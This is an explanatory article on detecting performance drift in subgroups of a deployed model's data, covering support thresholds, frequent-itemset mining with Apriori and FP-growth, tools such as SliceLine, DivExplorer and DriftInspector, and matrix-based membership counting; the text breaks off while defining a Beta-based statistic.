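# Detecting drift in subgroups of a deployed model's data: search cost, support thresholds and comparison windows

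## What is subgroup drift, and why can overall accuracy hide it?

Developers fit a machine learning model to past examples and then deploy it on new cases, such as loan applications to score or emails to check for spam. The world keeps changing after the model is fitted, so its predictions can get worse. Drift is a change over time in the data or in the relation between the inputs and the correct answers. When drift changes a measure such as accuracy (the share of predictions that are right), the result is called performance drift. Subgroup drift is performance drift in one part of the population, such as young women with private-sector jobs, while the model does about as well as before for everyone else.

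Computing accuracy requires the correct answers, called labels, which usually arrive after the prediction. An advertiser learns almost immediately whether a user clicked. Card fraud labels take days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make, and clinical labels can take months or years. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the "blind period". Some labels never arrive. For example, a bank that rejects a loan applicant won't find out whether that person would have repaid. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, list late and missing labels among the recurring problems in the 94 sources they reviewed. They also found that of the 78 sources presenting a monitoring method or tool, only nine included a test on a live system and 45 included no formal evaluation, so most of the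 evidence on monitoring comes from stored datasets.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual terms for two types of drift. Virtual drift is a change in p(X), the distribution of the inputs, as when a hospital starts to admit older patients. Real drift is a change in p(y|X), the probability of each answer given the input. It may occur when a new medical guideline alters how doctors treat patients, so that the same measurements go with a different outcome. Both types can happen together.

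Either kind can lower accuracy. Suppose a model is right for 95% of a hospital's younger patients and 75% of its older ones, and each group makes up half of the total. Overall accuracy is 85%. If the older patients' share rises to 60%, overall accuracy drops to 83%, even though accuracy within each group is unchanged. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, separate the two effects by applying the old error rates to the new mix of inputs. In the hospital example, this accounts for the whole drop. Any change in performance that it doesn't account for comes from the relation between inputs and answers.

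Singh and colleagues also use the figures 85% and 83%, for a hypothetical readmission model at two hospitals. They argue that a difference too small to matter clinically may hide a harmful loss for some subgroup of patients. The overall figures are the same with or without such a loss, so detecting it requires checking the subgroups.

### Items, subgroups and windows

The vocabulary for subgroups comes from frequent-pattern mining, the branch of data mining that searches for combinations of values that often occur together. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2025) uses this vocabulary for DriftInspector, a system that tracks a model's performance in many thousands of subgroups at once. Twelve invented records illustrate the terms for a model that predicts whether a person's income is low or high.

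| Record | Window | Sex | Age | Sector | Predicted | Actual | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reference | female | under 36 | private | low | low | yes |
| 2 | reference | female | 36 or over | private | low | low | yes |
| 3 | reference | female | 36 or over | public | high | high | yes |
| 4 | reference | male | under 36 | private | low | low | yes |
| 5 | reference | male | 36 or over | private | high | low | no |
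| 6 | reference | male | 36 or over | public | high | high | yes |
| 7 | current | female | under 36 | private | low | high | no |
| 8 | current | female | 36 or over | private | low | low | yes |
| 9 | current | female | under 36 | public | low | low | yes |
| 10 | current | male | under 36 | private | low | low | yes |
| 11 | current | male | 36 or over | private | high | high | yes |
| 12 | current | male | 36 or over | public | high | high | yes |

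The reference window holds records from when the model was working as expected. The current window holds the latest labelled records, and the monitor compares the two.

An item is one attribute with one value, such as sector=private. An itemset is a set of items, and it defines a subgroup containing every record that satisfies all of them. The support of a subgroup is the fraction of a dataset's records that belong to it. In the reference window, sector=private covers records 1, 2, 4 and 5, so its support is 4/6 (about 0.67). The itemset {sex=female, sector=private} covers two records (0.33), and adding age=under 36 leaves only record 1 (0.17). Adding an item can never raise the support. Subgroups may overlap, and record 1 belongs to all three of these.

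A monitoring system usually ignores very small subgroups. Its support threshold, s, is the minimum support a subgroup needs to be monitored.

The table illustrates both kinds of drift. Women under 36 account for one of six records in the reference window and two of six in the current one, which is a change in the inputs. Records 1 and 7 have identical inputs and get the same prediction, but the correct answer changes from low to high. This would happen if the relation between inputs and correct answers had changed, though two records are too few to prove that it has. Overall accuracy is five out of six in both windows, even though accuracy for women under 36 in the private sector falls from one out of one to zero out of one. The overall figure stays the same because the model gets record 11 right, whereas it got the matching record 5 wrong.

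### The arithmetic of dilution

Even without such a lucky offset, a small subgroup has little weight in the total. Take a subgroup that only just reaches the threshold, so that its support is s. Let the model's accuracy be a inside the subgroup and b outside it. Overall accuracy is then

s × a + (1 − s) × b.

If the subgroup loses d points while b and the subgroup's share stay the same, the new value is s × (a − d) + (1 − s) × b, and the difference between the two is

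fall in overall accuracy = s × d.

The same product holds for a larger subgroup, with its own support in place of s.

If a model's accuracy falls from 100% to zero on a subgroup with 2% of the records, overall accuracy drops by only two points. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) plot this case in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* and find that common global detectors, which use only the performance over all records together, often miss drifts in small subgroups. In a batch of 1,000 records, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a two-point dip will sometimes occur by chance. And if the model improves by about two points on the other 98% of the records, overall accuracy stays the same.

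Under this formula, many different subgroup changes can produce the same overall change. A two-point fall in overall accuracy could be a fall of two points for everyone, 20 points for only a tenth of the population, or 40 points for only a twentieth.

*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* gives a milder example than total collapse, using Adult, a standard dataset of census records, to predict people's income brackets. Women under 36 who work in the private sector make up about 10% of the dataset, and the model's predictions for them are almost perfect at first. Then their salaries rise as the gender pay gap narrows, but the model keeps predicting the old bracket. By the formula, a 50-point drop in accuracy for these women would lower overall accuracy by five points, and a 20-point drop would lower it by only two. The example illustrates the mechanism well, but it isn't evidence that real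 populations behave this way, because the researchers created the drift by flipping labels in the data.

In the same work, Giobergia and colleagues trained a spam filter on the oldest third of 33,716 dated emails from the Enron collection and ran it on the rest. They measured the false positive rate, the share of legitimate emails that the filter marks as spam. This rate rose from about zero to more than 0.8 for emails containing the words "date" or "schedule", while the rate over all emails did not rise. They read the emails and found that the company had started sending automated internal messages with those words after the training period. The dilution formula applies here too, except that the weight is the subgroup's share of legitimate emails, not of all emails. No one has a list of the true drifts in this archive, so it is unknown how many others the monitor missed.

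In a much larger study, *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on operations from 2013 at US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then measured the models' performance every quarter until 2023. The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. The researchers also ran a version that they updated whenever its predicted risks strayed from the observed risks across all patients. The updates helped both groups but did not close the gap between them. The whole dataset had 1.74 million operations, about 9% of them on women, so a ten-point loss among women alone would have lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

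### Watching the inputs or watching the performance

Drift detectors are either input-based, comparing the distribution of the inputs in the two windows, or performance-based, comparing accuracy or some other measure of how often the model is right. Input-based detectors need no labels, which is a great advantage during a long blind period.

Monitoring without labels also cannot detect a change in p(y|X) if p(X) stays the same, because the model computes its predictions from the inputs, so neither shows the change. Solozobov injected drifts into a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions and monitored it with a combination of label-free indicators. The indicators caught every shift in the inputs but missed the change in p(y|X) with unchanged inputs. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) got the same result on simulated streams of 20,000 records. A detector that learns to tell old inputs from new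 ones found a pure input shift within 1,000 records but missed every pure change in p(y|X). The income example is also a pure change in p(y|X), since the women's recorded attributes stay the same and only their pay goes up.

Input-based detectors can also raise an alarm over a shift that doesn't hurt the model's performance. For example, a clinic might see many more patients of a kind that its model already handles well.

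Performance-based detectors avoid both mistakes, but they have to wait for labels. In Oda's simulations, the detector that used labels took about 1,300 records to find a change in the relation. It took 2,300 when labels arrived 1,000 records late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 records late. A fall in accuracy also doesn't show what caused it. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that accuracy depends on the balance between the classes, so a performance-based detector can raise an alarm when only that balance has changed. For example, if a model is right on 95% of negative cases and 70% of positive ones, its accuracy falls from 92.5% to 87.5% when positives go from 10% to 30% of the cases, even though it handles each class as well as before.

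According to Giobergia and colleagues, most earlier work on drift in parts of a dataset compared input distributions, whereas DriftInspector tracks performance. Performance is the main case here because it is the natural thing to track when a model has stopped giving right answers to one part of the population. Tracking it works well where labels keep coming in at a reasonable pace, as in spam filtering and online advertising, but rather badly for a clinical outcome that takes ten years to observe.

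### The price of looking closer

Measuring accuracy separately in each subgroup avoids dilution, but nobody knows in advance which subgroup will fail, so the monitor has to check a great many of them, which takes computation. Record 1 in the table has three attributes and belongs to seven subgroups, one for each non-empty combination of its three items. The Adult dataset has 14 attributes, so by the same count each person in it belongs to 16,383 subgroups.

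Testing each subgroup also adds another chance of a false alarm. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate on unchanged data will produce about ten false alarms per thousand subgroups every time it runs, and engineers who get ten false alarms with every batch will soon stop reading the alerts.

A monitor also runs short of records quickly when it divides them by subgroup and then by time. Davis and colleagues had well over a million operations but could compare only Black and White patients by race, because the other groups were too small. Native American and Alaskan Native patients had 11,396 operations between 2014 and September 2023, or roughly 290 a quarter. About 2.3% of all operations in those years led to pneumonia. At that rate, a quarter's data for this group would contain six or seven cases with which to check whether the model still identified the patients at risk.

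## How many subgroups are there, and how does a support threshold limit the search?

An itemset either fixes an attribute to one of its values or leaves that attribute open. An attribute with d values therefore offers d + 1 choices, and a dataset whose attributes have d1, d2, d3 and so on values has

(d1 + 1) × (d2 + 1) × (d3 + 1) × …

itemsets. This total includes the empty itemset, which leaves every attribute open and covers all the records. In the table of twelve records, sex, age and sector have two values each, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 itemsets.

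The product grows very fast. Giobergia and colleagues also tested DriftInspector on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of faces with yes-or-no labels such as "wavy hair" and "young", and used 39 of the labels to define subgroups. With two values per label, there are 3^39 itemsets, or about 4 × 10^18. A computer that checked a million per second would need about 128,000 years. If only "yes" counts as an item, a subgroup can require wavy hair but not its absence. Each label then offers two choices, and the total falls to 2^39, or about 5.5 × 10^11, which the same computer could check in a little over six days.

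Most possible itemsets in a large dataset match no records. A record with u attributes belongs to only 2^u subgroups, one for each selection of its items. Records in the Adult dataset have 14 attributes, so each belongs to 16,384 subgroups, counting the empty itemset. Adult has 48,842 records, so at most 48,842 × 16,384 itemsets, about 800 million, match at least one record. With a support threshold of 1%, Giobergia and colleagues had 192,099 itemsets left to monitor.

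### Why a rare itemset ends a branch of the search

A search can find those 192,099 itemsets without counting the other 800 million. Every record that satisfies an itemset also satisfies every subset of that itemset, so adding items never increases support. If {sector=public} has support below the threshold, so does every itemset that contains sector=public, such as {sector=public, sex=female}, and the search can drop them all without looking at the data again. Itemsets that reach the threshold are called frequent.

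Unlike support, accuracy and error rates can rise or fall as a subgroup is narrowed. *Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with a commercial score for their risk of reoffending. The score's false positive rate is 8.8% over all defendants and 15.0% for African-American men. Adding a third item can move the rate either way. It is 26.7% for African-American men with more than three prior offences and 9.7% for those with none. A subgroup with an ordinary error rate may therefore contain a smaller one with a much higher rate, which a search would miss if it stopped at subgroups with ordinary rates. A search can safely stop at subgroups with low support, provided that missing small subgroups is acceptable.

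### Apriori, one level at a time

Agrawal and Srikant (1994), in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*, used this property of support to build an algorithm called Apriori. They designed it to find products that shoppers often buy together, but it works just as well on tables of attributes. It makes one pass over the data for each itemset length. Ten invented records illustrate the steps.

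| Records | Sex | Age | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | female | under 36 | private |
| 4 | female | 36 or over | public |
| 5, 6 | male | 36 or over | private |
| 7, 8 | male | 36 or over | public |
| 9 | male | under 36 | private |
| 10 | male | 36 or over | self-employed |

With a support threshold of 0.3, a subgroup must contain at least three of the ten records. Sector now has three values, so there are 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 itemsets, or 35 without the empty one.

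| Pass | Itemsets counted | Frequent itemsets, with their number of records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | male 6; 36 or over 6; private 6; female 4; under 36 4; public 3 |
| 2 | 12 | male, 36 or over 5; under 36, private 4; female, under 36 3; female, private 3; male, private 3; 36 or over, public 3 |
| 3 | 1 | female, under 36, private 3 |

The first pass counts single items. Only record 10 is self-employed, so Apriori drops that item and the eight longer itemsets that contain it. The second pass counts every pair of remaining items from different attributes, and six of the twelve pairs are frequent.

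To prepare the third pass, Apriori joins frequent pairs that have the same first item, which gives the triples {female, under 36, private} and {male, 36 or over, private}. It then checks whether every pair in each triple is frequent. The pair {36 or over, private} covers only records 5 and 6, so the second triple can't reach three records, and Apriori deletes it without counting it. The first triple passes the check, and the count confirms that it is frequent. There are no more attributes to add, so the search ends. It has counted 20 of the 35 itemsets and found all 13 frequent ones.

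The reduction is modest on ten records but large on real tables. Earlier algorithms read each record and extended the frequent itemsets they found in it, which produced many rare candidates. In one of Agrawal and Srikant's examples, the older method generates five candidates from a single record, while Apriori generates one. On a simulated dataset of 100,000 shopping baskets, Apriori took 3.8 seconds at a support threshold of 2% and 19.3 seconds at 0.5%. Another algorithm, SETM, took 41 and 1,639 seconds at the same thresholds. Both were slower at the lower threshold because there were more itemsets to count.

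### FP-growth and its tree

Apriori still has to generate candidates and scan the whole dataset for each itemset length. With 10,000 frequent items, it generates more than ten million candidate pairs in the second pass alone. *Mining Frequent Patterns without Candidate Generation* (Han, Pei and Yin, 2000) introduces FP-growth, an algorithm that generates no candidates and scans the data only twice, storing the information for the search in a tree.

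The first scan counts the single items, drops the rare ones and sorts the rest from most to least common. In the ten records, the order is private, male, 36 or over, female, under 36, public. The first three have six records each, so their order is arbitrary. The second scan sorts each record's items in this order and adds them to the tree as a path from the root. Records that begin with the same items share the start of the path, and each node stores the number of records that pass through it.

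```
root
├── private: 6
│   ├── female: 3
│   │   └── under 36: 3
│   └── male: 3
│       ├── 36 or over: 2
│       └── under 36: 1
├── male: 3
│   └── 36 or over: 3
│       └── public: 2
└── 36 or over: 1
    └── female: 1
        └── public: 1
```

The tree has 12 nodes for 29 occurrences of frequent items. FP-growth takes the items one by one, starting with the rarest, and looks only at the paths that lead to each item. Public is at the end of two paths. Two records reach it through male and 36 or over, and one reaches it through 36 or over and female. Along these paths, 36 or over appears in three records, male in two and female in one. Only 36 or over reaches the threshold, so {36 or over, public} is the only frequent pair that includes public.

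The paths to under 36 carry three records through private and female and one through private and male. Private appears in four of these records and female in three, so each is frequent together with under 36. FP-growth builds a smaller tree from just these paths and repeats the procedure inside it, which yields {female, under 36, private} with three records. The remaining items give the other pairs, and FP-growth ends with the same 13 itemsets that Apriori found.

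The FP-tree can be far smaller than the data. Han and colleagues tested it on Connect-4, a dataset of 67,557 records with 43 items each. At a support threshold of 50%, the tree stored 2,219,609 occurrences of frequent items in 13,449 nodes, a 165-fold reduction. They note that short records compress less well. In their tests, FP-growth was about ten times as fast as Apriori, and the gap widened as the threshold fell.

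However, a better algorithm doesn't reduce the number of frequent itemsets. If a set of 100 items is frequent, so are all of its subsets, and there are about 10^30 of them. The FP-tree can store the set as a single path of 100 nodes, but FP-growth would still have to output all 10^30 itemsets. A monitor would also have to track them all, so the number of frequent itemsets matters more for monitoring than the mining speed.

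### A ceiling on the number of subgroups

There is a simple upper limit on that number. Suppose a dataset has n records with u attributes each, and add up the supports of all its itemsets. Each record contributes 1/n to the support of every subgroup it belongs to, and it belongs to 2^u of them. The n records together contribute n × 2^u × 1/n, so the supports add up to exactly 2^u. If K subgroups have a support of at least s, these alone account for at least K × s of the total. Hence K × s can't exceed 2^u, and

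K ≤ 2^u / s.

For Adult, with u = 14 and s = 0.01, the ceiling is 16,384 / 0.01, or about 1.64 million. Giobergia and colleagues found 192,099 subgroups, a little under an eighth of that. The count is below the ceiling because many frequent subgroups contain much more than 1% of the data and rare itemsets also account for part of the total.

Since each of the 192,099 subgroups covers at least 1% of the records, the average record lies in at least 1,921 of them. A single wrong prediction therefore lowers the measured accuracy of at least that many subgroups on average, which is one reason drift reports tend to list many overlapping subgroups for a single cause.

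The formula doesn't include the number of records or the number of values per attribute. Even an attribute with a huge number of values can have at most 1/s frequent ones, because each record has only one value for that attribute. In *SliceLine*, Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) searched one day of data from the advertising company Criteo, with 192 million records, 39 attributes and 75,573,541 different items. At a threshold of 1%, at most 39 × 100 = 3,900 items could be frequent, and only 209 were.

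The support threshold also matters when numeric attributes are cut into ranges before mining. Pastor and colleagues prove that if a subgroup is split into finer ranges, at least one part has an error rate at least as far from the overall rate as the subgroup's own, because the subgroup's rate is a weighted average of the rates in its parts. In COMPAS, for example, the false positive rate for defendants with more than seven prior offences is further from the average than the rate for everyone with more than three. But a narrower range holds fewer records, so the part with the largest deviation may fall below the support threshold, and the search will then miss it.

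For CelebA, if both "yes" and "no" count as items, the ceiling is 2^39 / 0.01, or about 5.5 × 10^13, which is too high to be useful. The actual number of frequent itemsets would also be large. Any six of the 39 labels divide the photographs into 64 yes-or-no combinations, at least one of which must hold 1/64 of the photographs, or about 1.6%, which is above the 1% threshold. There are 3,262,623 ways to choose six labels, so there would be at least that many frequent itemsets of length six. Giobergia and colleagues report 26,597 subgroups in all, some with seven items, so they must have counted only the "yes" items. The subgroups they print do contain only those. Counting the absence of a feature as an item can therefore increase the size of the search by a factor of more than a hundred.

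### Why the count can still explode

According to the formula, halving the threshold doubles the ceiling. The real count can grow faster while it is well below the ceiling. With ten independent yes-or-no attributes, each splitting the records in half, an itemset with k items has a support of 1/2^k. A threshold of 10% then allows itemsets of up to three items, and there are 1,161 of these. At 5% the limit is four items and the count is 4,521. At 1% the limit is six items and the count is 26,025, which is 22 times the count at 10%.

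Real attributes are rarely independent, which makes the problem worse. If half the people in a dataset share the same values on 20 attributes, then all 2^20 subsets of those values, more than a million itemsets, have a support of at least 50%, and no reasonable threshold would remove them. Sagadeeva and Boehm had this problem with a US census dataset and a forest cover dataset, where groups of attributes vary together and even long itemsets cover many records. They had to stop the search at three or four items. On the Adult dataset, their search ran without a cap and had no candidates left after itemsets of 12 items.

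A small dataset can also be slow to search if it has many attributes. Pastor and colleagues mined six datasets at support thresholds down to 1%. Five took less than 20 seconds each, but the German credit dataset took up to 150 seconds, although it has only 1,000 records. It has 21 attributes, so each record belongs to about 2.1 million subgroups, and at a 1% threshold a subgroup needs only ten records to count as frequent.

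### Closed and maximal itemsets

Many frequent itemsets are redundant. In the ten records, everyone under 36 works in the private sector, so {under 36} and {under 36, private} cover the same four people. An itemset is closed if adding any further item lowers its support. {under 36} is not closed, because adding private leaves the support at 0.4. Of the 13 frequent itemsets, nine are closed, and each of the other four covers the same records as one of the nine. Pei, Han and Mao, who developed the CLOSET algorithm to find closed itemsets directly, say that closed itemsets have the same power as all frequent itemsets for finding association rules, but produce far fewer rules.

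A frequent itemset is maximal if adding any further item makes it rare. The ten records have four maximal itemsets: {female, under 36, private}, {male, 36 or over}, {male, private} and {36 or over, public}. Every other frequent itemset is a subset of one of these, so we can use the list to work out which itemsets are frequent, but not their supports.

An audit of a model on one fixed dataset loses nothing by keeping only closed itemsets, because two itemsets that cover the same records must have the same accuracy. In monitoring, however, the records change. Once a public employee under 36 appears in the current window, {under 36} and {under 36, private} are different subgroups, and the model may do badly in one and well in the other. A monitor that kept only the itemsets closed in the old data would have dropped {under 36}. Maximal itemsets are a poor choice for monitoring because they are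 the smallest subgroups that the threshold allows, so they have the noisiest estimates. A moderate loss of accuracy among all women could be hard to see in each of the small subgroups of women.

*Looking for Trouble* uses a looser kind of pruning, based on error rates. It removes an itemset from the results if leaving out one of its items hardly changes the gap between its error rate and the overall rate. On Adult, with a support threshold of 5% and a tolerance of five percentage points, this reduced 4,534 itemsets to 40. The pruning comes after the counting, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed for the search, but it makes the list short enough for a person to read.

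### How tools for auditing models came to use the threshold

Support thresholds came to model monitoring from tools that examine a model at a single moment. One of the first was Slice Finder, which Chung and colleagues describe in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018). They call a subgroup a "slice". The tool either fits a decision tree, which splits the data into slices that don't overlap, or searches through overlapping slices from short itemsets to long ones. The search stops once it has found a set number of bad slices, because Chung and colleagues were concerned that even a handful could overwhelm a user who has to act on each of them.

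Slice Finder is designed to favor large slices, but it limits its search by performance instead of support. When a slice is bad enough, by a statistically significant margin, the tool reports it and doesn't examine longer itemsets that contain it. This keeps the results short and general, but it can stop the search too early. Pastor and colleagues tested this on 50,000 artificial records with ten binary attributes, a to j. They planted errors in the records where a, b and c all had the same value, so the true sources were the itemsets {a=0, b=0, c=0} and {a=1, b=1, c=1}. With its default settings, Slice Finder returned only the six pairs contained in these triples, such as {a=0, b=0}. It found the triples when the researchers raised the margin required for stopping.

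Pastor and colleagues saw the same failure in a study with 35 computer science students, who had to work out where a model was biased. The bias had been planted in defendants over 45 with a misdemeanour charge. Most students who had Slice Finder's output named only one of the two items, age or charge, because the tool had reported each separately and stopped there. Pastor and colleagues designed both tests to compare Slice Finder with their own tool, and the second is only suggestive because it had about nine students per group. Still, the failure follows from the stopping rule and doesn't depend on the details of the tests.

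SliceLine, from Sagadeeva and Boehm, finds the worst slices exactly, and it borrows a minimum support from frequent-pattern mining to do so. By default a slice needs at least 32 records or 1% of the dataset, whichever is larger. The tool then ranks slices by a score that weighs errors against size:

score = α × (error rate in the slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (1 / support − 1).

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and only slices with a score above zero qualify. Adding items can raise or lower a slice's error rate, but it can't increase the number of errors, since the longer itemset covers a subset of the same records. SliceLine uses the sizes and error counts of shorter slices to calculate the highest score any longer slice could reach. It drops the branch if that score is zero or less, or if it can't beat the lowest score on the current list of results. Together, the support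 threshold and the score make an exact search possible on data where trying every itemset would be impractical.

The score acts as a second, softer threshold on size. Sagadeeva and Boehm set α to 0.95 in most of their experiments, which means a slice with 10% of the records scores above zero if its error rate is about 1.5 times the average. A slice with 1% of the records needs 6.2 times the average. If the model is wrong in 15% of all cases, it would have to be wrong in 93% of the cases in that small slice for the slice to appear in the results. This explains why lowering the support threshold to 0.01% barely changed their top scores, although it increased the running time more than tenfold on some of the datasets.

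SliceLine's implementations in Apache SystemDS, an open-source machine learning system, and the Python library sliceline let users set the minimum number of records in a subgroup and the maximum number of items that define it. The Python library defaults to ten records and four items. On Adult, ten records is a support of about 0.02%, which at most roughly 80 million subgroups can meet. The four-item limit lowers that maximum to about 7.2 million, because a record with 14 attributes belongs to only 1,471 subgroups of up to four items. According to the library's documentation, the minimum support "ensures statistical significance", but ten records are too few to guarantee that.

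DivExplorer, presented by Pastor and colleagues in *Looking for Trouble*, limits its search by support alone. It runs Apriori or FP-growth and, while counting the records in each itemset, also counts how many the model got wrong. One search gives the error rate of every subgroup above the threshold. The tool reports each subgroup's divergence, which is its error rate minus the rate for the whole dataset. The search never stops early because of what it finds, so it can't miss a subgroup above the threshold. In the artificial test, it ranked the two planted triples highest and took four seconds, compared with 18 for Slice Finder.

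Pastor and colleagues ignore subgroups below the threshold because error rates measured on a few records vary a lot by chance, and because a problem that affects few people matters less. In a shorter paper, *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021), they add that the threshold gives the search a stopping point. They set the threshold in that paper at 0.5% for a dataset of 21,791 law students and at 1.75% for COMPAS, about 100 people in each case.

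These reasons justify different thresholds. Chance fluctuations depend on the number of records in a subgroup, whereas the computation needed for the search depends largely on the minimum share of the dataset that a subgroup must cover. In the German credit data, a 1% threshold means ten people, and an error rate for so few is close to meaningless. In the Criteo data it means 1.9 million records, and far smaller subgroups would give precise estimates. The claim that small subgroups matter less is a value judgement, and someone auditing a model for discrimination against a small minority would probably reject it.

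DriftInspector takes this approach from DivExplorer. It mines the training data once, with Apriori or FP-growth, and keeps a fixed list of every subgroup above the threshold. Giobergia and colleagues justify the threshold mainly by relevance, since there is no point in monitoring men between 100 and 120 inches tall if the data contain none. Selecting by support rather than performance also suits drift detection, because a monitor has to include subgroups where the model is doing well but may fail later. Slice Finder and SliceLine look for subgroups where the model is doing badly now. That kind of search would have missed the young women in the income example, for whom the model's predictions were almost perfect before the drift.

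## How can every remaining subgroup be checked on each new batch of data?

DriftInspector enters deployment with a fixed list of subgroups, 192,099 of them for the Adult dataset. For each new batch of labelled records, it must find the members of each subgroup, measure how often the model was right about them, and compare the result with the reference window. Giobergia and colleagues write the whole list as a matrix of zeros and ones, so that one matrix multiplication finds the members of every subgroup. Checking the subgroups one at a time would require searching the Adult batch 192,099 times.

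### Describing records by their items

The developers need to describe each new record using the same items they used for mining. For a table such as Adult, the items come from the columns, with numbers cut into ranges. For photographs, they can come from labels, the camera or the date, and the developers might keep only the month from a timestamp accurate to the second. The items don't have to match the model's inputs; the CelebA subgroups came from labels such as "wavy hair", although the model took pixels as input.

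The ranges have to stay the same after training. If the developers moved an age limit from 36 to 40, the subgroup of young women would gain members without any change in the population. A value that never occurred in the training data has no item, so a record with a new sector can belong only to subgroups that don't specify a sector.

### Finding the members by multiplication

The record matrix, P, has a row for each record in the batch and a column for each item. An entry is 1 if the record has the item and 0 if it doesn't. The subgroup matrix, G′, has the same columns and a row for each subgroup, with a 1 for every item in the subgroup's itemset. G′ stays the same after mining, so each batch needs only a new P. Here are the rows for records 7, 8 and 10 from the table of twelve records, followed by the rows for three subgroups.

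| Row | female | male | under 36 | 36 or over | private | public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Record 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Record 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {private} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {female, private} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {female, under 36, private} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the matrices means multiplying each record's row by each subgroup's row, entry by entry, and adding up the results for each pair. An item adds 1 if it appears in both rows and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of the subgroup's items that the record has.

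| Record | {private} | {female, private} | {female, under 36, private} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Items required | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A record belongs to a subgroup if its count equals the number of items the subgroup requires. Record 7 therefore belongs to all three subgroups, record 8 to {private} and {female, private}, and record 10 only to {private}.

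Giobergia and colleagues get the same memberships from a slightly different calculation. They divide each row of G′ by the number of items in it, which gives a matrix G whose rows each sum to one. The product is then the fraction of a subgroup's items that the record has, and rounding down turns every fraction below one into zero:

M = ⌊P × Gᵀ⌋.

Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns swapped so that the matrices can be multiplied. M is the membership matrix, with a 1 wherever a record belongs to a subgroup. Record 8 has two of the three items in {female, under 36, private}, so its fraction is 2/3 and its entry in M is 0.

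According to the published description of G, each column sums to one, but the formula given there divides by row totals, and only the row version works. In the example, dividing by column totals would change the entries for female to 1/2 and those for private to 1/3, and leave the one for under 36 at 1. Every record would then score 1/3 for {private}, so that subgroup would have no members. Record 10, a man, would score 1 + 1/3 for {female, under 36, private}, which rounds down to 1, so he would be counted in a subgroup of women.

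Rounding down can also go wrong with the correct matrix, because computers store most fractions only approximately. The Python documentation page *Floating Point Arithmetic* gives the example of adding 0.1 ten times, which yields 0.9999999999999999 instead of 1. A record with all the items of a ten-item subgroup could get this total, and rounding down would exclude it. Adding 1/6 six times in the same arithmetic also falls just short of 1. A program that followed the formula literally could therefore find no members of any six-item subgroup in either window, and so would never report drift there.

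SliceLine uses the same kind of multiplication without this problem. Sagadeeva and Boehm leave the ones in the subgroup matrix undivided, so the products are whole numbers, which computers add exactly. They then check whether each count equals the number of items required. Because SliceLine works through itemsets of one length at a time, it can compare all the counts with a single number. A monitor with subgroups of mixed lengths would compare the counts in each column with the length of that column's subgroup, as in the table of counts.

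Whole-number counts also handle the empty itemset, which represents the entire population. Its row in G′ contains only zeros, so dividing by the row total would divide zero by zero. With counts, the empty itemset requires zero matching items and every record has zero, so every record is a member.

### From members to accuracy

The next step uses two lists with one entry per record. List A has a 1 for each record that the model got right, and list B has a 1 for each record that it got wrong. For every subgroup, DriftInspector adds up the members' entries in A to get α and their entries in B to get β. The subgroup's accuracy is

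α / (α + β).

These sums are also matrix products of the lists with M, so the computer again handles all subgroups in one operation. In the example, the model was wrong about record 7 and right about records 8 and 10.

| Subgroup | Members | α | β | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {private} | 7, 8, 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| {female, private} | 7, 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| {female, under 36, private} | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

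The same sums give other measures when the lists change. For a spam filter's false positive rate, A marks the legitimate emails that the filter flagged, and B marks the legitimate emails that it let through. Spam emails have a 0 in both lists, so they don't affect the rate. If 30 of the 40 emails in a subgroup are spam, its false positive rate depends on only 10 emails.

The method works for any measure that is a share of records. It doesn't work for the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, because it depends on pairs of records. If a model predicts a quantity such as a price, its developers have to choose a yes-or-no event to track, for example whether the prediction is within 10% of the true price.

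A monitor can find each subgroup's members as soon as the records arrive, because this step requires no labels. Once the labels are in and the sums are complete, it can delete the membership matrix, because it needs only each subgroup's α and β from that batch. The totals for a window of several batches are the sums of the batch totals. Giobergia and colleagues used five batches per window in their main tests.

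### The t statistic

To allow for chance variation in a subgroup's measured accuracy, DriftInspector uses a method from DivExplorer. Pastor and colleagues treat the model's answer on each record as the toss of a coin that comes up "right" with an unknown probability, which is the model's true accuracy in the subgroup. Before any records come in, they assume that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After α right and β wrong answers, Bayes' rule gives a Beta distribution for the true accuracy. Its mean, m, and variance, v, are

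m = (α + 1) / (α + β + 2)

v = (α + 1) × (β + 1) / ((α + β + 2)² × (α + β + 3)).

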